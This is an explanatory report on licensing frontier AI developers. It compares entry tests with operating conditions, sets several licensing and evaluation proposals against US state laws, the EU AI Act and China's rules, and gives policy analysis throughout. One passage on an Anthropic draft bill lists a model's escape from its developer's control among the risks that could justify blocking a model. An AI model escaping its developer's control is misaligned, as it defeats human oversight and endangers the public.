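# Licensing frontier AI developers: entry tests and operating conditions

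## What a licence does and where frontier AI stands

Licensing frontier AI developers would require companies to get government permission before building or releasing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and legislators, academics and other companies have since proposed their own versions. Neither the United States nor the European Union has enacted a licensing scheme. Governments already license airlines, banks, nuclear operators and pubs, and experience with licences like these is the main evidence on how a licence for AI developers would work.

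### Permission to start, and rules for carrying on

A licence is official permission to do something that is illegal without it. The authority that grants a licence can also refuse, limit, suspend or withdraw it. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) stress in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a government body reviews the application and deliberates before it gives permission. After that, the threat of sanctions is used to enforce the standards.

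A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the American airwaves, traces licensing to a 1217 revision of Magna Carta that required a licence for transfers of crown land (Brookings, *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, 2024). In 1552 Parliament extended the requirement to alehouses to curb the "abuses and disorders" there.

A pub licence involves two kinds of requirement. Someone who wants to open a pub typically has to satisfy the licensing authority that they have no serious convictions and know the law on selling alcohol. This is an entry test, which an applicant must pass before starting. Once the pub is open, the publican must refuse to sell beer to children, stop serving at the permitted hour and keep the noise down. These are operating conditions, which the licence holder must meet while it operates. The authority uses different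 evidence for each. Before the pub opens, it has only papers, references and perhaps an interview, all about a business that does not yet exist, but afterwards it can send an inspector to see how the pub is run.

A publican may be convicted of fraud two years after getting a licence. Many regimes therefore require continuing fitness, meaning that a firm must go on meeting the entry test for as long as it holds the licence. Under English hospital rules, for example, a National Health Service trust must not "appoint or have in place" a director who has been responsible for serious misconduct. English football leagues run a comparable test on club owners. The first owner to fail it, at Chester City in 2009, already owned the club, and he failed because he had since been legally disqualified from directing any company. He transferred control to his son, so a test of one person's character evidently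 does little when that person can hand the business to a relative.

### What an entry test looks at, and the need test

The usual entry test covers management, technical competence, money and character. Hospital directors in England meet the management test by having the qualifications, skills and experience that their office calls for. For technical competence, Guha and colleagues point to the education and examinations that American states demand for many occupations, and to the certified safety course that some states require of gun owners. The same gun laws test character through a check for felony convictions and, in some places, an interview with a police officer. A football club owner generally fails the financial test if he is filing for bankruptcy, or if a club went through two unconnected insolvencies while he was a director.

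All of this is evidence about the applicant, and any number of applicants can pass. Under a need test, the authority instead decides whether the market needs another firm, regardless of the applicant's quality. For example, a magistrate might find that an applicant for a pub licence is honest and well trained, but refuse her because the street already has four pubs. The applicant can do nothing to improve her application, and the owners of the four pubs gain most from the refusal.

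Guha and colleagues draw a similar distinction between licences that maintain a minimum standard and licences that ration something scarce, either because it is naturally limited or because the government wants less of it, as with pollution. Radio licences ration frequencies, because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. The former FCC chairman, whose agency oversees more than three million radio licences, argues in the Brookings essay that these licences shifted from protecting the public to protecting their holders. He expects the same of AI and calls a licence an "anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment".

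The radio precedent applies only partly to AI. A regulator allocating a frequency has to exclude some applicants, but AI models are not scarce in the way airwaves are, as the essay acknowledges. A pure fitness test could admit every AI developer that passes. Whether it would admit many in practice depends on how much it costs to pass, and the history of radio offers little guidance on that.

### Registration, general duties and product approval

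Registration is the lightest of the instruments that people confuse with licensing. It requires people to notify the authorities and give them information, but the authorities cannot refuse entry on the merits. Failing to register can still be a crime. In the United States, anyone who agrees to act as an agent of a foreign government or other foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days, and a wilful failure to do so can bring five years in prison. The department accepts the filing without assessing the agent's suitability.

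Large AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register with New York by 1 January 2027, through a portal the state opened in November 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Neither company has to persuade the state that it is fit to build AI.

The test of a licensing regime is whether an official can refuse permission, whatever the procedure is called. Pesticide approval in American law is called "registration", but Guha and colleagues class it with licensing because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before it lets anyone sell it.

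A general legal duty applies to anyone who fits the description in the statute, as soon as they fit it, with no prior contact with the authorities. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, mostly works this way, requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Such a duty can have exactly the same wording as an operating condition, but the penalties differ. A licence holder that breaks a condition can lose the right to trade. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the maximum penalty under the Californian law as $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

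The Brookings essay argues against relying on that threat. It holds that any behaviour important enough to be a licence condition should be required of every company that offers AI, licensed or not. This is persuasive for fraud and discrimination, which small firms can commit as easily as large ones. It is less persuasive for duties that only make sense at the frontier, such as guarding a very capable model against theft by a foreign state. The essay also doesn't explain how an authority would get a very rich company to obey.

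Product approval gives an official the power to refuse, but the permission covers only one product, such as a drug, an aircraft type or an AI model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defines it as a framework through which government clears a product for development, production and marketing, and applies it to a model's training, the release of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and access to it over the internet. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a version in July 2026. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, frontier models would at first undergo voluntary review, and would later have to pass a standards body's tests before their makers could deploy them in the United States.

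| Instrument | Before the firm starts | Can the authority refuse? | Sanction for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The firm files information | No, not on the merits | Fines, sometimes prison |
| General legal duty | Nothing | No | Usually fines or a court order |
| Product approval | The firm shows that one product meets the standard | Yes, for that product | The product can come off the market |
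| Licence for a firm | The firm passes an entry test | Yes, for the whole business | Limits, suspension or loss of the licence |

The United States improvised a form of product approval in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models and stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that any foreign person, inside or outside the country, would need an export licence to use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026) describes a shutdown of nearly three weeks. Meanwhile, after talks with the government, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *The US now has a de facto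 model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the practice as licensing in effect, though not in law.

In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staff member complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for general release, and predicted that officials would therefore refuse every request for it. That prediction was too strong, since officials withdrew the controls on Anthropic within days. The complaint still shows why a licence needs a published standard. Without one, a company cannot prepare an application and an official has no basis for defending an approval.

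According to the Commerce Secretary's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The export licence had applied to two named models, but the undertakings that came with its removal cover the company's conduct and extend to models it has not yet built.

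### Licensing the firm, the model or the data centre

An AI licence could attach to the company, to a particular model or its training run, or to the computing facility where training happens. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how several licences might fit together. Microsoft would obtain a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a model in one of them, and a third to offer the finished model to customers. Smith also allows for a single licence, which is the closest of his designs to licensing the company itself. A developer would need it before starting any work and would keep it only by meeting requirements through to deployment.

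Each choice has a weakness that another would cover. Approval at release comes too late if, as Smith warns, thieves have already copied the model from a badly secured computing cluster. Guha and colleagues describe two difficulties with approving models in general. Developers build these systems without one particular use in mind, so a regulator has no obvious equivalent of the car crash test. Developers also update them often, and somebody has to decide when an update is large enough to need a new application. A licence for the firm remains valid when models are updated, but it gives the regulator little information about any given model, and a well-managed, well-funded company can still train a dangerous one.

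Controls on a facility have the advantage that they could in principle be physical. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would not carry out a very large training run without a cryptographic licence. An authority would issue the licence after the developer passed an audit, and could later revoke it by declining to renew it. Even this scheme relies on an audit of the developer. An authority that wants to test a company's management, finances and character has to examine the company, whatever the permit covers.

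### The firms in question

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Because capability is hard to measure in a statute, lawmakers mostly define the category by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. California uses the higher figure and adds a revenue threshold for its heavier duties. Very few firms qualify. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. When Trump gathered the industry's leaders in September 2026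 to sign a voluntary accord, six chief executives signed, one of them from the chipmaker Nvidia. The rules that bind these companies in the United States and Europe mostly tell them what to publish, test and report, and no official checks beforehand whether a company is fit to enter the business. Congress may add to these duties, but in early December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found several bills in circulation and no consensus on which ideas would pass. The leading proposals, such as independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, would also regulate how companies operate.

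A government that wanted to go further and license these firms would have to settle three questions:

- Can it separate the entry test from the operating conditions? Conditions can plainly exist without an entry test, as California's duties do. The reverse is harder to picture, because an applicant who must prove that it can keep a model secure will hand over a security plan, and the regulator will then want the applicant to stick to it.
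- How do other licensed industries divide the two? Airlines, nuclear operators, banks, brokers, universities, telephone companies and energy retailers have all had to pass some official check before trading, and their regulators have had decades to find out what a check at the door can catch.
- Do the conditions themselves keep new firms out? Guha and colleagues observe that a disclosure rule can cost so much to obey that it works as a licensing scheme or a ban. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter account of the same research, warns that licensing could concentrate the market in a few well-resourced companies, and extends many of its concerns to registration, disclosure and audits. If that is right, a government could abolish the entry test and still find that nobody new had entered.

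## What the proposals for licensing AI developers would test

Most plans for licensing AI developers would test a model before its release or impose safety duties on the company that makes it. Few would test the competence of the company's managers. Only one, proposed in an opinion essay from October 2026, would make financial cover a condition of the licence. Many of the plans contain no entry test that a government could separate from the operating conditions.

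The important distinction between clauses is whether they concern the applicant, one model or the developer's later conduct. Some clauses fall into two of these categories, such as one requiring a developer to submit a shutdown plan with its application and then follow it.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

The licensing proposal Altman took to the Senate in May 2023 tied the licence to the power of the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who opposed it, wrote in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that OpenAI and others wanted licences only for the most powerful models, above a threshold of training compute. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that, as Smith describes it, also called for licensing advanced models, so a company would again need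 a licence because of what it trained.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treated licensing more cautiously. It was written by academics and company staff, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper proposed that governments set safety standards, require registration and reporting, and make developers comply. To secure compliance, governments could either license developers or give a supervisory authority the power to punish offenders. The licence would cover deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI.

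The standards such a licence would enforce all concern models. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, match the terms of release to the risk they found, and keep monitoring it after release. For the most advanced systems, Anderljung and colleagues also suggested a risk assessment before training. A developer could complete this assessment before starting work, but it would still concern the planned model and reveal little about the company.

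Smith defines a licensing system as one in which developers register with a government body, which then requires them to follow certain practices. Such a licence could consist entirely of operating conditions, though his own designs assume an official who can withhold it. Besides the single licence and the licence for each stage, he allows for a licence that a developer needs only at deployment but that also sets requirements for how the model was trained. A developer that hoped to sell its model would then have to follow the security rules from the start, before any official had looked at the model. A developer would never have to apply for this licence if it kept the model for its own use.

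Smith would require developers to work in secure facilities on secure hardware, control who can access the model and guard against disloyal staff. They would evaluate the model at intervals during training, again before release and continuously afterwards, and might have to monitor users' inputs and the model's outputs. An official could check the security measures before training begins, because the building and its access controls exist before the model does, so these measures could serve as a test of technical competence. Smith opens his essay with the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, took him back and lost five of its six members. He presents this as evidence of the limits of self-regulation, but none of his conditions would have an official examine a company's board.

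The most detailed of the early schemes is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. It applies to any model that a developer plans to train above a large compute threshold, and it runs as follows:

1. Before training, the developer applies for a training authorization. The authorization specifies the model, a timetable and estimates of how its capabilities will grow, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
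2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a certification basis. The regulator lists the requirements for legal release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each of them.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets the legal conditions of release, with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

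A developer must get the training authorization before starting the work, and an official can refuse it, so it resembles an entry test. But it covers one training run, and the developer has to apply again for the next model. The check on security measures is the part that concerns the company itself.

To support testing products, *Certified Safe* cites Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American drug company sold in 1937. The company's laboratory had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but the medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A toxicity test would have caught the problem, but a check on the directors' records and the company's accounts very likely would not have. The example is weaker for AI, because a chemist can test for a known poison, while *Certified Safe* lists the lack of reliable experiments among the main obstacles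 to its scheme. Whether a company can be trusted with a model matters more when officials can learn less from testing it.

### ControlAI's three licences, and whether anyone could enforce them

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written by the campaign group ControlAI after the 2024 Seoul AI summit, would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that could issue licences. A developer would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 operations. To get it, the developer would present a detailed plan for reducing risk, including a procedure for shutting down a system that became unacceptably dangerous.

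Data centres and cloud companies that could perform more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. A data centre at that limit would take more than three years to train a model at the 10^25 threshold, so the licence would cover far smaller facilities than those frontier developers use. Applications built on a licensed model would need a third licence, granted automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

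The risk plan is an entry test of technical preparation, since training could not lawfully begin without it. ControlAI proposes no checks on an applicant's directors, accounts or past conduct. Most of the remaining rules ban developers from building certain kinds of system. One forbids AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems, and a developer that broke it could lose its licence and face prosecution. Yet OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, reports early signs that AI is already speeding up AI development. If the regulator applied this operating condition literally, it might have to turn away every leading developer.

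In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that any government could enforce a licensing rule. They pointed out that a malicious developer can ignore the rule and train anyway, so the authority has to monitor data centres. That works only while dangerous models need a lot of hardware. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the most capable open language models when they wrote, took 384 chips and 60 days to train, which they estimated cost less than $1 million. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most, after which too many people could afford to build such models for anyone to police them.

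One reply is that the frontier gets more expensive even as any given level of capability gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* puts the largest training investment up to 2017 at $600,000 and the cost of the most capable models of 2024 at over $100 million. The companies at the frontier therefore stay few and visible, and an authority can license them even if last year's models are widely available. This answers the objection for dangers that only the newest models pose, but not for those that appear at a fixed level of capability, such as useful advice on making a biological weapon, because more people can afford that level every year.

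They also feared that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, they share its security flaws, and every employer that uses it may reject the same job applicants. Part of this objection rests on seeing licences as a way to stop AI from spreading, like controls on nuclear weapons, but none of the proposals described here would cap the number of licences or ask whether the market needs another developer. The objection would still hold if the requirements cost so much that only a few companies could meet them.

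### Regulating the company by its spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law should cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research, regardless of which models they train. Their sample wording sets the threshold at $1 billion a year. They consider training compute a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in a vetoed California bill, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Compute is also hard to count, since a legislature would have to decide, for instance, whether to count a training run twice if it fails and the developer restarts it.

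They add that some of the worst risks come from events at the company rather than from a model's properties. A foreign state might steal an important algorithm, a badly vetted employee might sabotage a safety system, or the company might quietly abolish an internal safeguard. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product risky overnight. What a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory, by contrast, seldom makes the drug more dangerous. This is the proposals' best argument for examining the company itself.

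Even so, Ball and Ramakrishnan set out a range of possible requirements without endorsing any of them, and they don't ask for an entry test. The lightest requirement would have companies disclose their riskiest activities. Under stricter ones, companies might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or bring in independent auditors before high-stakes decisions. The strictest would be like the controls on nuclear power, with a licence for each site, constant inspection, security clearances for staff and formal training for operators. The chief risk officer is a management requirement, and the clearances and training would test the people who do the work.

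A spending threshold is an awkward entry test, because a company that spent $1 billion last year is already a frontier developer. The sample wording partly solves this by also covering a company that plans to spend that much in the current year, so a legislature could require a licence before the company spends the money. Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion is manageable. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already know how to look through such structures, and the split would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models that lag behind the frontier, which the falling costs described by Narayanan and Kapoor would let developers build without reaching the threshold. They warn that strict controls on possessing and using such models could threaten personal liberty.

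### OpenAI and Anthropic: duties without a licence

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, published three years after Altman's appearance in the Senate, proposes mandatory evaluation rather than a licence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

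The blueprint's other requirements are operating conditions, such as reporting serious incidents and protecting unreleased models from theft. OpenAI would also have large developers hire an outside auditor every year to review their compliance, including their internal controls and governance structures. This review of how a company is managed would happen only after it was already in business.

Anthropic (2026) set out a stricter plan, its Advanced AI Framework, in the same month. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly research budget above $1 billion. They would publish a safety framework and name the corporate officer primarily accountable for it. This would make it clear whom to blame, but the agency would have no say in whether that person was suitable. Developers would also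 certify each year that they had followed the framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would review the risk report and publish its own view.

The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals would both apply something like an entry test to assessors. OpenAI would have CAISI certify outside organisations before they could carry out technical assessments of developers. Anthropic suggests exploring licences for evaluators, who would have to certify their independence and might have to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. Anthropic is concerned that developers will shop around for a lenient evaluator, and one remedy it suggests is assigning highly rated evaluators at random. It is a little odd that even a small evaluator might have to prove its fitness before starting work, while the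 company it evaluates could train a frontier model without permission.

Anthropic's framework also lists ways for government to stop a dangerous model. In one version, an agency could act if a developer had failed to publish the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could impose fines, restrict access to a released model in extreme cases, or bar the developer from deploying any further covered models until it had fixed the problem. Barring deployment would work much like suspending a licence, although the developer would not hold one. Anthropic also suggests safeguards against abuse of these powers, such as requiring the agency to go to court and preventing it from relying on its own risk assessment.

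The Institute for Security and Technology calls this an FAA-style regime, but the comparison is loose. Under *Certified Safe*, which does follow the aviation process, the developer waits for permission, whereas under the mechanism just described it may release the model unless the agency finds a violation. The burden of proof also differs, since an applicant for a licence must show that it meets the standard, while here the government must show that the developer has fallen short.

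A draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress would put a heavier burden on the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if the harm was foreseeable and imminent, and would exceed $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. These limits matter to Anthropic because it had to shut down its best models in June.

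The draft would also require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. If the department cannot turn anyone away, registration is a weaker check than the licence Anthropic had suggested in June. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that none of the incidents leading developers had disclosed had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power could still be useful because it depends on a risk of such harm rather than the harm itself, but the government would have to prove an imminent danger of a kind that nobody has yet seen.

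Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's leaked draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Hassabis's standards body

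In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private, industry-funded body that supervises US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body's board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would become compulsory once they had proved reliable.

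The plan also has a "Frontier Lab" status for companies but, unlike an entry test, it comes after a model is built. A company earns the status when its model scores highly enough on the body's benchmarks, so it has already trained the model that the body might worry about. Hassabis would then encourage these companies to vet key personnel, maintain strong internal cybersecurity and give safety research enough resources. Vetting staff and funding safety work are close to what a fitness test would examine, but he leaves both to encouragement even once the model tests become compulsory. He doesn't adopt the part of the Finra model that requires brokerage firms to pass an official check before they trade.

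One advantage of his approach over a licence to train is that it would apply to any frontier model offered in the American market, whatever its country of origin. An American official cannot easily stop a Chinese company from training a model in China. Chinese competition was already pressing in July 2026. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of models.

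The administration was also considering a Finra-like body that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal found it unclear what the body would assess or who would pay for it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing on outside testing and on bodies that certify compliance and can limit access to dangerous systems. OpenAI's June blueprint doesn't fit that description, because the evaluator it proposes could not stop a release. None of the three companies' plans would have an official approve a developer before it began training.

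### A licence that looks at money

The proposal closest to a financial entry test appeared in an essay published by Common Dreams in October 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Under the proposal, Congress would forbid any public offering by a frontier AI developer that lacks a federal licence. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment, along with insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". The government could also pause training or deployment.

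The argument starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The essay treats this as a privilege the state grants on the understanding that someone will insure, regulate or otherwise compensate the harm a company does to others. It acknowledges that nobody can pay compensation for an existential catastrophe, so it also calls for power to halt the work in advance. Insurance would therefore help with serious accidents that leave someone to compensate. The essay doesn't estimate how much cover a developer would need or consider whether an insurer would sell it.

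The essay also raises a more original concern, that a developer might be unable to afford to stop. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, about 80 per cent of it under contracts it could not cancel. A company with such bills has a strong reason to keep going when its own safety staff advise a pause. The essay proposes letting the government order a pause that no contract could override. It also proposes that the SEC make Anthropic disclose what insurance exists, who would bear the cost of a catastrophe, and whether its computing contracts allow a safety pause without penalty. A licensing authority could ask any applicant the same questions.

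The Common Dreams essay suggests that Congress consider making executives and directors personally liable, under civil and criminal law, for a catastrophic failure. The threat might improve their conduct, but it would not stop an unsuitable person from taking the job. As worded, the licence would apply to companies that sell shares and to those already listed, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, so a developer that stayed private could avoid it. The essay observes that licensing did not destroy the drug, aviation or nuclear industries, but their survival doesn't show how hard it became for new firms to enter them.

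### The clauses sorted

| Proposal | Entry test for the firm | Operating conditions | Test or block on a model | Management or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | None proposed; a licence to develop is left open | Outside scrutiny, monitoring | Possible licence to deploy | Neither |
| Smith | Secure premises and hardware, if checked before training | Access controls, evaluation, monitoring | Safe behaviour shown before release | Neither |
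| *Certified Safe* | Security measures, checked for each training run | Continued safety and security measures | Training authorization and deployment card | Neither |
| ControlAI | Risk plan and shutdown procedure | Hardware tracking, customer checks, banned capabilities | Licence for applications that extend a model | Neither |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Nuclear-style licence, as one option | Disclosure, risk protocols, audits | None proposed | Chief risk officer, staff clearances, as options |
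| OpenAI | None | Annual audit, incident reports, security | Evaluation with no power to refuse | Auditor reviews governance |
| Anthropic (framework) | None | Risk reports, outside evaluation, security | Block after a violation, as an option | Named accountable officer |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None reported | Testing, safety plans, incident reports | Court order if the risk is imminent | Neither reported |
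| Hassabis | None | Good practice, encouraged | Test before US release, eventually compulsory | Staff vetting and safety resources, encouraged |
| Common Dreams | Licence before selling shares | Submission to an ordered pause | Independent evaluation before deployment | Insurance, compensation funds, directors' liability |

The proposals for licensing AI developers consist mostly of safety duties, though many also rely on testing a model. Their entry tests are mostly technical and cover a developer's security system or emergency plan. The few clauses on management are optional or take effect once the company is running. None of these clauses describes what would disqualify a director, and no proposal specifies how much capital a developer should hold. A regulator that wanted to judge a developer's character or finances would have to write its own test.

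A proposal's wording is limited evidence of how an official would apply it. Someone verifying a developer's security under *Certified Safe* might well want to interview its managers. ControlAI's proposal may omit finances deliberately, or only because it covers a whole regulatory system in a few pages. A proposal also cannot show that its entry test would keep out a dangerous developer. No government has yet run such a test on an AI company, so the evidence has to come from industries where regulators have turned applicants away.

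### Whether the licence adds anything to the standards

Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman who wrote the Brookings essay, holds that the standards matter more than the licence because they should bind every company, licensed or not. The 2026 proposals lend his view considerable support. OpenAI and Anthropic turned many of the duties that earlier writers had attached to a licence, such as testing, outside scrutiny and security, into direct obligations. Anthropic's proposal also includes the option of barring a developer from further deployments, a sanction usually associated with licensing.

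Direct obligations do not require a regulator's decision before the work begins. A developer with poor security would be breaking Anthropic's proposed rules from the day they applied to it, but the agency might find out only from a later report or the theft of a model. *Certified Safe* would have the regulator check security before the work began. The benefit depends on whether officials can recognise poor security in advance, and on how much the check delays developers whose security is good.

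Wheeler's objection is therefore strongest against a licence that only repeats duties the law could impose on everyone. ControlAI's requirement for a shutdown procedure, for example, could be an ordinary legal duty. The objection is weaker against an insurance requirement, because a developer without cover could cause enormous harm before anyone enforced the rule, and would then be unable to pay. A legislature could require every developer to insure itself without creating a licence, as many countries do with motorists. But an official would have to check the developer's cover before training started, and be able to stop a developer that had none, which amounts to an entry test.

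## What AI laws and bills require

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a frontier AI developer to get government approval before it starts training. New York and Illinois come closest: from January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before operating in either state, but neither state can reject a company that files one. China's rules are the closest to an entry test now in operation, because its internet regulator can keep an AI service from the public. These rules apply to the service, though, and a company can train a model without going through them.

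| Law | Who is covered | Before starting | Afterwards | Can an official refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Nothing | Safety framework, a report with each release, incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Large developers file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | No |
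| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Large developers file a statement every year and pay a fee | As in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Notice to the European Commission, which may fall due before training ends | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | No, but the Commission can seek a model's withdrawal |
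| China's generative AI rules | Services open to the public that could sway opinion | Security assessment and filing | Control of content, labelling, handling of complaints | Yes in practice, for the service |

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 supplied most of the wording for the New York and Illinois laws. In all three, the heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These duties centre on a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than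 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The developer largely sets its own standard. The laws set no minimum for any of the ten subjects, and a company violates them by failing to follow what it published. A company can therefore reduce its risk of a violation by promising less, though publishing a thin document may be embarrassing. Developers must also publish a report on each new model, with a summary of their risk assessments, "before, or concurrently with" release, but nobody in the state government has to read it first.

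The revenue threshold uses the previous year's revenue, which makes it a poor basis for an entry test. Suppose an independent start-up raises $5 billion and spends it all on training a model, with nothing yet to sell. Under the three state laws, it would have to publish a short report when it released the model and report any critical safety incident. It would not have to write a safety framework, or file a statement in New York or Illinois, until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, when it would already be an established company.

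The preamble to SB 53 addresses part of this gap by stating that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need more legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must give yearly advice on the law's definitions, taking into account, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it. Any licence to train would depend on this, because a company would have to know that it needs a licence in time to apply for one.

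An earlier version of SB 53 was stricter. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's supporters dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, both in response to opposition.

### The filing requirement in New York and Illinois

Section 1428 of New York's law, published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), is the part that most resembles a licence. It forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, offices, owners and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. The company renews the statement every two years, or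 sooner if the model gets a new owner or the information changes.

A regulator running a character test would start from much the same list of owners. But nothing in section 1428 lets the office reject a complete statement because, for example, one of those owners has been convicted of fraud. The office can decide what other information the form requires, so it could add questions about managers or security, but it would still have no power to act on a bad answer. By contrast, New York's Department of Financial Services, which runs the office, already decides who is fit to open a bank.

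The list also gets shorter when a company sells shares to the public, because a listed company has to name only holders of 50 per cent or more. Anthropic was preparing such a sale in October 2026 and would probably have no holders to name once listed.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against a company that failed to register. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to submit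 a required document. These larger penalties might also apply to a missing disclosure statement. Even so, a company with billions in revenue could pay them and keep operating, which it could not do if it lost a licence.

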